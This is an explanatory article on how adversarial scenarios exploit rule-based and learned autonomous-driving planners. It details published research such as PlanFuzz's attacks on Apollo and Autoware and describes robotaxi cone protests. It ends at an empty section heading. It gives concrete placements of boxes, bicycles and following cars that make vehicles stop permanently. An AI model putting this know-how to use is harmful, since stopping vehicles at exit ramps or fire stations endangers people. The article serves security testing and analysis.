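# How adversarial scenarios exploit rule-based and learned driving planners

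## Planners, scenarios and what it means to exploit one

A self-driving car's software works in stages. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a description of which objects are around the car, where they are and how fast they are moving. The planner uses that description to decide whether to go, stop, yield or change lane, and works out a trajectory. Control then converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. Engineers write some planners by hand as rules, train others on driving data, and increasingly combine the two.

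An adversarial scenario is a traffic situation searched for or optimised to make the planner under test fail. The car running the planner is called the ego vehicle. Hand-written and learned planners have different weaknesses that such a search can exploit. A rule often compares a measurement with a fixed number, so a small change in the scene can reverse the decision. A trained network has no such hand-written number, but it can fail in situations unlike its training data. Researchers disagree about which type is easier to exploit, partly because they use "rule-based", "learned" and "exploit" to mean different things.

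### From route to trajectory

Planning usually has three layers, as Hu, Chang and Wang set out in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025). Route planning picks the roads from start to destination. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre, such as following, changing lane or yielding. Trajectory planning computes the positions and speeds needed to carry out the manoeuvre over the next few seconds. In its textbook form, trajectory planning is an optimisation that finds the controls with the lowest total cost over a series of time steps, subject to the car's dynamics, its speed and steering limits, and the space occupied by other objects.

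Route planning does not depend on what nearby traffic is doing, so an adversary on the road has little influence over it. The two lower layers do depend on traffic, and ideally a planner would solve them together, but that takes too much computation. Hu and colleagues note that working systems therefore commonly use simple rules to narrow the problem first.

### Rule-based planners

The simplest kind of rule is an if-then statement. Suppose the ego vehicle needs to move into the left lane and its software follows this rule: change lanes if the car behind in that lane is at least 12 metres away and the car ahead is at least 8 metres away, otherwise stay. (The numbers are invented.) If the gap ahead is large enough, the ego vehicle changes lanes when the car behind is 12.1 metres away but stays when it is 11.9 metres away. A driver in the left lane can therefore block the lane change for as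 long as the software uses this rule, by keeping the gap just below the 12-metre threshold. Baidu's open-source Apollo software uses a rule of this type to decide whether an object blocks a lane.

Not every hand-written planner works like that. The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is a formula for following the vehicle ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, and driving researchers later took it over as a planner. It gives the car's acceleration as

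$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The car measures its own speed *v*, the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed Δ*v*. The desired gap *s*\* grows with speed and closing speed. An engineer sets the other parameters. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran IDM as a planner with the values below, from their supplementary material.

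| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₀ | desired speed | the speed limit |
| *s*₀ | gap to keep when standing | 1.0 m |
| *T* | time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1.5 s |
| *a* | maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² |
| *b* | comfortable braking | 3.0 m/s² |
| δ | how late the acceleration fades as the car nears *v*₀ | 4 |

For example, on a road with a limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h), the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind a car doing 8 m/s. The closing speed is 2 m/s, so the desired gap is 1 + 15 + 20/(2√3), or about 21.8 metres. The speed term is (10/15)⁴ ≈ 0.20 and the gap term is (21.8/20)² ≈ 1.19. The acceleration is therefore 1 − 0.20 − 1.19, or about −0.38 m/s², which is very light braking. Changing the gap by a metre changes the braking only a little, to −0.27 m/s² at 21 metres and −0.51 m/s² at 19 metres. The vehicle switches between speeding up and slowing down at a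 gap of roughly 24.3 metres, but that value isn't written into the code, and the acceleration passes smoothly through zero there.

"Rule-based" and "thresholded" are therefore different properties. IDM is entirely hand-written, yet Treiber and colleagues describe its acceleration as a continuous function of speed, gap and closing speed. They also call the model collision-free, which its braking term explains. If stopping short of a standing obstacle requires a steady deceleration of 1 m/s², the term produces only about a third of that, but if it requires 5 m/s², the term produces about 8 m/s². The model therefore brakes harder than a steady stop would require early in an emergency, which brings the situation back under control.

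However, the guarantee covers only a single lane in which nobody cuts in. The formula needs a vehicle ahead to measure, and separate code selects that vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle is following at 10 m/s with 60 metres of clear road, on the same street as before, and another car, also at 10 m/s, cuts in 8 metres ahead. When the software assigns that car to the lane, the commanded acceleration drops from +0.73 to −3.2 m/s². The drop is sudden because the formula, though smooth, depends on a yes-or-no decision about whether the car is in the lane.

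PDM-Closed, the planner that Dauner and colleagues built out of IDM, contains more such choices. It works as follows:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centreline.
2. It forecasts where nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists will be over the next 8 seconds, on the assumption that each keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 proposals. Each is an IDM trajectory with one of five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the speed limit) and one of three sideways positions (on the centreline, or a metre to either side).
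4. It simulates 4 seconds of each proposal with a model of the car and its controller, since a real car never tracks a plan exactly.
5. It scores the results. A collision that would be the ego vehicle's fault, leaving the drivable area or driving against traffic multiplies the score down, in the worst cases to zero. Progress, time to collision and comfort make up the rest.
6. It picks the proposal with the highest score, unless even that one would end in a collision within 2 seconds, in which case it brakes as hard as an emergency demands.

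The 2 seconds in the last step are an explicit threshold. The choice among 15 proposals can also change abruptly, although no single number in the code marks where. When two proposals score almost equally, a slight shift of a neighbouring car can change which one wins, and the ego vehicle's target speed may jump by a fifth of the speed limit. A planner's decision boundary is the set of scenes at which its decision flips, whether or not the code states it explicitly.

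An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, a competition on a large benchmark of recorded city driving, though PDM-Closed is often cited as the winner. PDM-Hybrid combined a rule-based planner with a learned component that adjusted the later part of the trajectory. In the design that Dauner and colleagues published, the adjustment starts 2 seconds into the trajectory and nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds, so the driving was rule-based in practice.

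The rule-based family also includes much older and more elaborate methods. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), Look built sixteen textbook planners by pairing four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing speeds along it. Some of them optimise a hand-written cost function and contain few if-then rules. A rule-based planner follows the rules written into it, which may not include the rules of the road. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a simulated test of 34 traffic signs, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues found that standard planners, including IDM, both obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of cases. The hand-written planners had not been given rules for these signs.

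### Learned planners

Most learned planners start with imitation. Engineers train a network on recordings of human driving to output what the human did next. PlanT-2, one of the planners that Smirnova and colleagues tested, is an imitation planner that uses a transformer, the network design behind language models. In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in a simulator without human examples, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. CaRL, another planner they tested, earned reward for completing routes. With either method, the planner learns traffic law and courtesy only to the extent that the recordings or the reward reflect them.

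Diffusion planners start with random noise and remove it in steps until a trajectory remains. This is useful because a road often allows several good trajectories. If half the human drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average aims at the obstacle, while a diffusion model can produce either of the real choices. A related design uses a learned score to choose from a fixed vocabulary of candidate trajectories. According to *Off the Rails* (2026), both designs commonly use a learned score to choose among candidates, and where no safety filter follows, that score alone determines what the car does. Here too the decision flips wherever two candidates tie, but an engineer can't find that boundary by reading the code.

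End-to-end models take in raw sensor data, typically camera images, and output a trajectory or the steering and pedal commands. The term describes where the input begins, not how the model is trained, so one model can be end-to-end, use diffusion and have learned by imitation followed by reinforcement. An end-to-end model can also have separate internal parts. UniAD, a much-studied research model, has learned parts for tracking, mapping and forecasting, followed by a learned planner and finally an optimiser that pushes the path away from space the model predicts to be occupied. Look used this structure to replace only the planner and leave UniAD's perception unchanged.

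### What companies put on the road

Among the companies that describe their planners, most now let a learned model propose the driving, and several put a separate check behind it.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, stated in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that a generative model produces trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning in simulation. A later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), adds that the layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. This makes Waymo's planner a combined one, although the company calls the checking layer "AI-based" and neither post makes clear how much of it consists of hand-written rules.

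Tesla, by contrast, uses a single network trained end to end, from sensor inputs to controls, according to a post by its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Tesla's product page states that the feature needs active driver supervision and does not make the car autonomous, so a human driver remains as backup if the planner fails. Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), also places the British firm Wayve and the Canadian firm Waabi in the end-to-end camp. In the same article, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios noted that this standard also favours the company with the longest record.

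NVIDIA's DRIVE AV runs an end-to-end model alongside a safety-certified perception and planning stack, according to its product page. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving and the classical one adds guardrails, according to the company's announcement. Motional was moving in the same direction in February 2025. Its engineer Alexander Hu wrote in *Technical Speaking* (2025) that rule-based planning had become brittle as its rules came into conflict in unforeseen ways. In the replacement, a learned model generates trajectories, an optimiser adds more, and a second learned model ranks them. Before any of these products, Woven by Toyota tested a learned planner in San Francisco with a rule on top that kept the car a minimum distance from a red light.

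Zoox and Baidu have disclosed less. Amazon Science explains in *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* that the planner receives forecasts of up to about 8 seconds, updated every tenth of a second. This doesn't establish whether rules or a neural network then make the decision. One Zoox job advertisement describes a collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with the main software. Another seeks an engineer for learned trajectories, which is weak evidence that Zoox is moving toward learned planning and no evidence of what its cars use today. Baidu advertises a large driving model called ADFM, along with safety redundancy, on its Apollo site. The open-source Apollo code that researchers often attack is not a reliable guide to what Baidu's robotaxis now run.

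### Exploitability and the adversary

Exploitability is how easily an adversary with stated powers and a stated search budget can make a planner fail when a good response exists. A comparison between planners is valid only if it accounts for every part of this definition.

An adversary's powers include what it controls (a car, a pedestrian, a parked object) and how far it may depart from normal behaviour. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), two methods altered recorded traffic to attack the same learned planners. The method that moved the attacking car by a median of 23.7 metres caused more failures than the one that moved it by 9.4 metres. One would expect larger changes to cause more failures, so the difference is not evidence about the planners alone.

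An adversary's powers also include its knowledge of the planner. A white-box search uses the planner's code, weights or gradients, while a black-box search only observes what the planner does. The method in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) needs only the ego vehicle's planned trajectory to tailor a scenario to it. Sometimes an adversary needs even less information about the planner it attacks. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that an attack policy trained against one planner stayed effective against a planner of a different design without retraining.

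The budget is the number of attempts, usually simulator runs. A planner that fails after ten attempts is easier to exploit than one that fails after ten thousand. The scenario must also be avoidable, because no planner can prevent a collision when a car swerves into the ego vehicle from a metre away.

The adversary in nearly all of this research is a tester who looks for failures in order to repair them. A malicious person could use the same search but would face quite different constraints. The tester can reset the simulator and place a car to the centimetre, whereas someone on the street has to judge distances by eye, risks an injury or a wrecked car, and acts in view of the ego vehicle's cameras. However, a trick that works on one vehicle probably works on every vehicle with the same software. A weakness that appears only when a gap is between 11.8 and 12.0 metres is useful to the tester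 but nearly useless to a prankster, who can make the vehicle stop by stepping off the kerb, without any search. Hu and colleagues note that pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers already often impede autonomous vehicles at intersections, but do not suggest that these people mean harm.

Manipulated traffic also differs from manipulated sensor data. With manipulated traffic, the objects are really there and perception may report them perfectly, but the planner responds badly. Manipulating sensor data means corrupting the input, as *Off the Rails* does. It slightly alters camera images, or adds printed-looking patches to objects in simulation, so that the learned score favours a dangerous trajectory. This raised collision rates by up to 50 per cent across four planners. A patch is a physical object too, but it works through its pattern, whereas a traffic cone works through its position. The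 comparison between rule-based and learned planners mainly concerns attacks of the second kind, which rely on where objects are. A patch can't directly corrupt the input of a planner that reads only object positions, but it can corrupt the images used by the perception software that supplies those positions.

### Two ways to fail, and the places to measure them

A planner can fail by hitting something, or by stopping or abandoning a manoeuvre when it was safe and permitted to proceed. Reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other. The easiest way to prevent collisions is to make the planner brake for everything, but an adversary can then make the vehicle stop wherever they choose. An unnecessary stop holds up the traffic behind and can cause a rear-end crash.

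Some attacks target both failures at once. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), two cars hem in the ego vehicle from different sides. The main effects are lost progress and a shorter time to collision, while compliance with traffic rules barely changes. The outcome also depends on the planner's own habits. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) tested two diffusion planners in 25 scenarios in which a car cut in and braked. Both scored markedly worse, and in the cases examined closely, both only braked and did not try to steer around the attacker.

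Whether a test can detect either failure depends on whether it runs in open or closed loop. In open loop, the planner's output is compared with what a human driver did in a recording, and the car follows the recording regardless. In closed loop, the planner drives the simulated car, so its actions change what happens next. The two kinds of test can rank planners in opposite order. On nuPlan's scale of 0 to 100, Dauner and colleagues' simple learned planner PDM-Open scored 86 in open loop but at most 54 in closed loop, where its small errors compounded until the car left the road. IDM scored 38 in open loop and about 77 in closed loop. An adversarial scenario unfolds through actions and reactions, so only closed-loop results provide much evidence of exploitability.

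Three test beds recur in the literature:

- **nuPlan** turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore into 15-second scenarios, in which the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow IDM.
- **CARLA** is an open-source simulator with artificial towns and synthetic sensor images, where complete systems can drive in closed loop.
- **nuScenes** is a dataset of recorded street scenes with sensor data, which researchers use for open-loop scoring and as raw material for generated scenarios.

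nuPlan gives the planner the true position of every object it includes, so a failure there cannot come from a misread camera image. It has oddities of its own. Objects enter the simulation when the original recording car first detected them, and one can therefore appear directly in front of an ego vehicle that has taken a different line. Its scoring also treats the two failures unequally. A collision with a moving road user that is the ego vehicle's fault sets the scenario's score to zero. Hesitation does so only if the ego vehicle covers less than 20 per cent of the human driver's progress. By nuPlan's published weights, a planner that manages 30 per cent and is otherwise faultless still gets 78 points out of 100, so an adversary who specialises in unnecessary stops could do a great deal of damage before the headline score showed it.

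## The case that fixed thresholds make rule-based planners exploitable

The case against rule-based planners rests mainly on unnecessary stops. The argument has five steps:

1. A rule compares a measurement, such as the free space beside a parked object, with a constant.
2. The decision jumps where the measurement crosses the constant, so a centimetre can separate driving on from stopping.
3. The constant ignores context. An engineer picked one number in advance for wide lanes and narrow ones, fast traffic and slow.
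4. The same scene produces the same decision every time.
5. Anyone who finds a scene in which the constant gives the wrong decision can therefore cause the failure at will, on every vehicle that runs the software.

The fixed threshold matters more here than the abrupt switch from going to stopping, which every planner has to make somewhere. If the planner switched exactly when the car no longer fit through a gap, an adversary could stop the car only by blocking the road. But no single threshold is right for every road, so on some roads the planner will sometimes stop even though the car would fit, and an adversary can exploit those cases. The abrupt switch makes the result all-or-nothing, and so easy to predict.

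Like a rule-based planner, a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, unless it starts from random noise, as diffusion planners do. On the street, measurements vary slightly from one moment to the next, so an adversary would place objects well past the threshold rather than right at it.

### Two boxes beside a narrow lane

The clearest worked example, from *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), is the Apollo 5.0 code that checks whether the ego vehicle's lane has enough room to drive in. The code starts with the two lane lines as the limits of the free space, then moves them inward to account for nearby stationary objects. For an object on the left, it moves the left limit to the object's right-hand edge plus a safety buffer of 0.4 metres, unless the limit is already further in. It treats objects on the right the same way, with the sides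 reversed. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide with its mirrors, the code marks the lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car then stops permanently.

Urban lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 metres. Two boxes just outside such a lane, one on each side, each take 0.4 metres off its width. That leaves 1.9 metres, which is less than the car's width of 2.11 metres, so the car stops even though the lane is empty. It would have fitted between the boxes with about 30 centimetres to spare on either side.

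The boxes have to stand quite close to the lane. If *W* is the lane width and the boxes stand *d*₁ and *d*₂ metres outside their lane lines, the free space by Apollo's reckoning is

$$F = W - (0.4 - d_1) - (0.4 - d_2)$$

as long as both distances lie between 0 and 0.4 metres. (A box further out has no effect.) The lane counts as blocked when *F* is less than 2.11. In a 2.7-metre lane this means that *d*₁ + *d*₂ must be less than 0.21 metres. Placed symmetrically, each box must therefore stand within about 10 centimetres of its lane line. If one box touches the line, the other can be up to 21 centimetres out. A single box outside the lane is never enough, because it leaves at least 2.3 metres.

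By the same formula, with both boxes touching the lines, *F* falls below 2.11 only if the lane width *W* is below 2.91 metres, so the trick fails in wider lanes. Wan and colleagues ran Apollo on straight single-lane roads 2.7, 3.0 and 3.5 metres wide, and by this arithmetic the trick works only on the narrowest. A 0.4-metre buffer can be reasonable, but it fails here because the planner applies it unchanged in a lane only 59 centimetres wider than the car.

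The boxes don't need to be level with each other. With the latest version of Apollo at the time, they could be up to 5 metres apart along the road, which made them look less like a trap.

Autoware, another open-source driving system, has the same weakness, but its threshold is larger. It generates a set of parallel candidate paths and rejects any that pass within half the car's width plus 1.2 metres of a stationary object. According to Wan and colleagues, two boxes can rule out every candidate on a road up to 4.35 metres wide. Beside a 2.7-metre lane, each box can stand more than 80 centimetres outside the line. Two boxes left roughly at the roadside would be enough to stop Autoware, whereas stopping Apollo this way takes an unusually narrow lane and some care with distances.

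### Searching for unnecessary stops

Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to find both weaknesses. This testing tool places objects around the ego vehicle and looks for arrangements that make it stop or give up a manoeuvre without good reason. The researchers call the result a semantic denial of service, after the attacks that make a website unavailable.

Such a tool needs a way to recognise an unnecessary stop. A collision is easy to detect, but a stop may be perfectly correct, for instance if the box stands in the middle of the lane. PlanFuzz therefore relies on what Wan and colleagues call planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, a set of constraints on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner must keep up as long as the objects meet those constraints. For following a lane, the invariant is

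$$\big(\text{every nearby object meets its constraint}\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the planner does not stop}$$

A stationary object meets its constraint if its whole outline lies outside the lane. A pedestrian must either stand still off the road or have a predicted path that stays off the road and doesn't head towards it. A vehicle must either keep to another lane or follow the ego vehicle at a safe distance, driving no faster than it does. Wan and colleagues took these conditions from driving norms, such as those in California's driver handbook.

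PlanFuzz generates objects at random, moves any that break a constraint to a permitted position, and runs the planner. It uses comparisons inside the planner's code to judge which arrangements come closest to triggering a stop, then keeps those and varies them further. It gives the planner the true position and size of every object, so faulty perception can't cause a failure.

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. They recorded 40 simulated drives in eight situations: following a lane on single-lane and multi-lane roads, changing lanes, borrowing the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, crossing three kinds of intersection, and parking. Autoware's drives covered only lane following. The search found nine separate weaknesses, with at least one in each planner.

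| Situation | Planner | What the adversary does | Effect | Cause in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | puts objects just outside the lane | permanent stop | 0.4 m side buffer |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | follows closely in the ego vehicle's own lane | no lane change | 2.5 m sideways threshold |
| Borrowing the oncoming lane | Apollo | puts an object in front of the vehicle that blocks the lane | permanent stop | mistakes the two for a traffic queue |
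| Borrowing the oncoming lane | Apollo | puts two boxes off the road | permanent stop | probable programming error |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | stands off the road near the crossing | permanent stop | distance threshold |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | walks away from the intersection | emergency stop, possibly permanent | crude test of walking direction |
| Stop sign | Apollo | parks two bicycles off the road | permanent stop | 5 m search distance |
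| Following a lane | Autoware | puts objects outside the lane | permanent stop | 1.2 m side buffer |
| Following a lane | Autoware | drives two cars in the neighbouring lanes | emergency stop | 1.2 m side buffer |

Seven of the nine weaknesses can cause a permanent stop. All seven weaknesses found in Apollo appear in both versions tested and in version 6.0, the newest at the time. The search found none in parking or at intersections without signs or signals.

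Six of the nine fit the threshold argument closely, because a fixed distance extends further than the road layout justifies. The other three come from other flaws in hand-written logic. In one, Apollo treats a stationary vehicle with something in front of it as waiting in a queue, so it waits too. In another, the code is meant to assess each obstacle separately but carries values over from one to the next. In the third, Apollo uses the angle between a pedestrian's walking direction and the line to the car to classify whether they are approaching, so someone who has already crossed and is walking away along the road can be classed as approaching. Apollo also treats unknown moving objects as pedestrians, so Wan and colleagues suggest that an adversary could hold the car indefinitely by sending out a few small robots in turn.

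The researchers checked every finding by hand and report no false positives, but they judged the findings against invariants they had defined themselves. Some of those invariants are easier to accept than others. Nobody would defend waiting for a parked bicycle, but many drivers would slow down or wait a moment for a person standing beside a crossing, so Apollo's failure in that case is that it keeps waiting indefinitely.

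### Three attacks in simulation

Wan and colleagues built full attacks from three of the weaknesses. They ran the complete driving systems, including perception and control, in a simulator and repeated each attack more than ten times.

The attack on Autoware used two cardboard boxes beside a single-lane road. The car began to brake as soon as it detected them and stopped about 10 metres short. It was still there half an hour later, and an inspection of the code confirmed that it would never have moved. The team then took a Lincoln MKZ with a lidar sensor to a car park, marked out a 3.5-metre lane, and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. Autoware detected both objects and chose to stop in every frame of the recording. UC Irvine (2022), the lead researchers' university, presented this as a test of how driverless cars react, but a person drove the car for safety while the team recorded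 the sensor data. This open-loop test shows that the attack works despite real sensor noise, but it did not make a driverless car stop.

The second attack took place at a four-way stop. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits until they have left. It assigns each one to the nearest lane within 5 metres, which is more than the width of a motorway lane, and doesn't exclude parked bicycles, so a bicycle left on the pavement can end up on the list. To avoid waiting forever, Apollo proceeds after a time limit if only one vehicle or bicycle remains on the list. This safeguard also relies on a fixed threshold, so a second parked bicycle is enough to disable it. In the simulator, two bicycles kept the car at the stop line of an empty intersection.

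In the third attack, a following car kept Apollo from changing lanes. Apollo gives up a lane change if any part of a nearby vehicle is within 2.5 metres of the centre of the target lane. Half a lane is less than 2 metres wide, so this zone reaches into the lane that the ego vehicle wants to leave. If a car 2.11 metres wide drives in the middle of that lane, the distance from its nearer side to the centre of the target lane is the lane width minus 1.055 metres, which is less than 2.5 metres whenever the lanes are narrower than about 3.55 metres. An attacker can therefore block the lane change by following the ego vehicle within about 8 metres, without touching the target lane. In a 3.6-metre lane, the attacker has to drift 5 centimetres towards the target lane. The ego vehicle can reroute, but the attacker can keep following it.

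### Causes and proposed fixes

Only the carried-over values look like an ordinary programming error that a patch would fix. Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to overcautious settings or logic, which they consider much harder to fix. The obvious remedy is to shrink the buffers, but engineers may have tuned them to prevent collisions, and nobody outside the project can tell how much of the margin is unnecessary.

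The researchers propose two other directions. One is to vary the margin, chiefly with speed, since a slow car needs less room. The margin would also have to account for vehicle size and road conditions, and they leave the design to future work. The other is to detect the attack itself, for example by recognising a suspicious arrangement of roadside objects. This seems less promising, because a driving system that learned to ignore suspicious boxes would have to identify them correctly. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, told UC Irvine that vehicles can't distinguish an object left on purpose from one left by accident.

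### Attacking a cost function

Hand-written planners that weigh costs have no single threshold to cross, but they still contain fixed numbers. Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, in *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, attacked OpenPlanner 2.5, a planner from a European self-driving shuttle programme. It generates parallel tracks along the route, gives each a cost, and follows the cheapest:

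$$C = w_{1}C_{\text{centre}} + w_{2}C_{\text{transition}} + w_{3}C_{\text{ahead}} + w_{4}C_{\text{side}} + w_{5}C_{\text{visibility}}$$

The five terms penalise leaving the central track, jumping between tracks, the risk of a lengthways collision, the risk of a sideways collision, and poor visibility. The fixed numbers are the weights on these terms. When two tracks have nearly equal total penalties, a small error can decide which one the planner chooses, as with PDM-Closed's proposals.

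Roberts and colleagues tested attacks on a car's position data rather than moving anything on the road. They assumed that the adversary had already broken into the car's internal network and could falsify this data, or delay the messages carrying it, while the car overtook a slower vehicle. They simulated the manoeuvre 300 times without an attack and 100 times with each version of the attack.

| Attack | Manoeuvre completed | Collision |
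|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% |
| Position shifted sideways by 20–25 cm | 24% | 24% |
| Position shifted sideways by about 1 m | 0% | 13% |
| Position shifted lengthways by 20–25 cm | 24% | 23% |
| Position shifted lengthways by about 1 m | 0% | 34% |
| Messages delayed by 0.3 s | 51% | 20% |
| Messages delayed by 0.6 s | 47% | 21% |
| Messages delayed by 1 s | 29% | 41% |

Collisions fell at the largest sideways shift because the car mostly braked and got stuck in the passing lane. Collisions rose with the two shorter delays, although Roberts and colleagues describe those delays as having little effect, which is true of completed manoeuvres. Part of the rise may not be real, because the published outcomes for the unattacked runs add up to only about 90 per cent.

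This is weak evidence for the threshold argument. Roberts and colleagues attribute the damage from small sideways shifts to fluctuating costs and more frequent jumps between tracks. But the average number of jumps barely rose, from 7.1 without an attack to 7.5, although lengthways shifts raised it to between 9 and 11. More importantly, any planner that receives a false position for its own car is likely to drive badly, and the study includes no learned planner for comparison. OpenPlanner also failed almost half the time without an attack. The results show that it tolerates position errors poorly in a difficult manoeuvre, but they don't show that its fixed weights are the cause.

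### People who stop robotaxis

People do stop robotaxis on purpose, often with traffic cones. In July 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with one simple trick* (Taylor, 2023) reported on a "Week of Cone" by Safe Street Rebel, an activist group that opposed the expansion of robotaxi services in San Francisco. The group told people to put a cone gently on the bonnet of an empty car. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, the car's side lights then flash orange and it stays where it is until someone removes the cone. The group did this dozens of times. Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little impact on its fleet.

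It remains unknown why a cone disables the cars, and neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about it from NPR, the American public radio network. A radio report carried by LAist said that the cone confuses the sensors, which would make it a problem of perception. Stopping could also be a deliberate safeguard, since driving with an unexplained object on the bonnet may be unsafe. Either way, the trick differs from the boxes beside the lane, where the planner has accurate information about the objects and still makes the wrong decision. Wan told NPR that driving software tends to be overcautious because a safety violation would be so serious, but his research used open-source systems, not either company's software.

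A more recent case comes from Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026. A man in a Toyota Corolla has been stopping in front of the company's cars, placing cones around them and throwing eggs. Waymo counts at least 30 episodes, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which quotes a press report. The company spent about $2,000 on cleaning and had to take the cars out of service temporarily. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges.

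Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, gives two explanations for why the cones work: Waymo programs its cars to treat cones as no-go zones, and the cones obstruct the cameras. He attributes neither to Waymo, and for the second he links only to an earlier article in the same outlet, Futurism. The Corolla also complicates the case, because any planner should stop for a car parked across the robotaxi's path. The cones may only keep the robotaxi from steering around the car.

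The incident that most resembles the threshold argument involved no adversary. Wan and colleagues cite a passenger's video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes in a construction zone, although the cones there did not block its way. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner, but they note that there is no official explanation. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, which appears to describe the same incident, reports that the autonomous-vehicle researcher Bryant Walker Smith was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to stay put until the team could take over.

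These cases show that people want to stop robotaxis and can do so easily, but not that a fixed threshold was responsible in any of them. The activists in San Francisco and the man in Denver didn't need to know the threshold at which a planner's decision changes, because an object on the bonnet or a car in front is enough to stop a robotaxi.

### Objections

The argument applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a lane is free or whose turn it is, which are a large part of city driving. The weaknesses that PlanFuzz found are in the layer that makes these decisions. Not every rule has a threshold, and a smooth speed formula such as IDM gives an adversary no sudden stop to trigger, but it doesn't help once the decision layer has classified the lane as blocked.

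A stronger objection is that engineers can make the constants depend on context. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Apollo's buffer were 0.2 metres plus 0.02 metres for every metre per second of speed. At 10 m/s the buffer would be 0.4 metres, as before, and two boxes touching the lines of a 2.7-metre lane would still block it. But the buffer would shrink as the car braked, and below about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) the lane would count as free again. The adversary could then slow the car down but not stop it. The rule would need some care, because if the car sped up again before reaching the boxes, the lane would count as blocked once more. It would still contain a threshold, but one much closer to the point where the car really doesn't fit. This objection largely defeats the claim that rules are exploitable by nature. The remaining problem is practical, since an engineer has to anticipate which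 circumstances matter for every constant in a large program.

Wan and colleagues also didn't test any learned planners, so their study can't show that rule-based planners are *more* exploitable than learned ones. A learned planner might also stop for boxes beside the lane. They left learned planners out because, in 2022, they considered them experimental, hard to debug and unable to guarantee that the car follows safety rules. That reason is out of date, now that most companies that describe their planners let a learned model propose the driving. Their invariants could easily be used to test learned planners, since they refer only to the objects on the road and the behaviour expected of the car.

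PlanFuzz reads the planner's source code, which an outsider normally doesn't have. Wan and colleagues designed it for developers, and their threat model separates finding a weakness from using it. Someone who already knows that two bicycles at an intersection will trigger a weakness can place them there without seeing the code. Finding weaknesses also depends less on the code than it might seem. When the researchers replaced the guided search with random placement under the same constraints, it still found all nine weaknesses, in about three and a half minutes on average instead of 46 seconds. However, these runs started from scenes already known to contain a weakness, and they took place in a simulator, where failed attempts have no consequences. Someone on the street would have to try each arrangement on a passing robotaxi. That might be feasible for a fault like Autoware's, which doesn't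 require precise placement, but it would take a lot of patience with Apollo's boxes.

Finally, a needless stop may be a better mistake than a failure to stop. Wan and colleagues largely accept this, and they expect companies to choose overcautious settings because a single fatal crash can end a business. However, an adversary can choose where the stop happens, and they mention the entrance of a fire station and the exit ramp of a motorway as places where it would do real harm. In *Demo*, a short companion paper, Wan, Shen and colleagues simulated a stop at an exit ramp. Two objects beside the ramp made a vehicle running Autoware stop sharply, and the vehicle behind ran into it. None of the reports on the cone protests in San Francisco or the trapped cars in Denver mentions such a crash, and in both places people stopped cars that could be boxed in or approached on foot, not cars at motorway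 speed.

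## The case that learned planners are more exploitable

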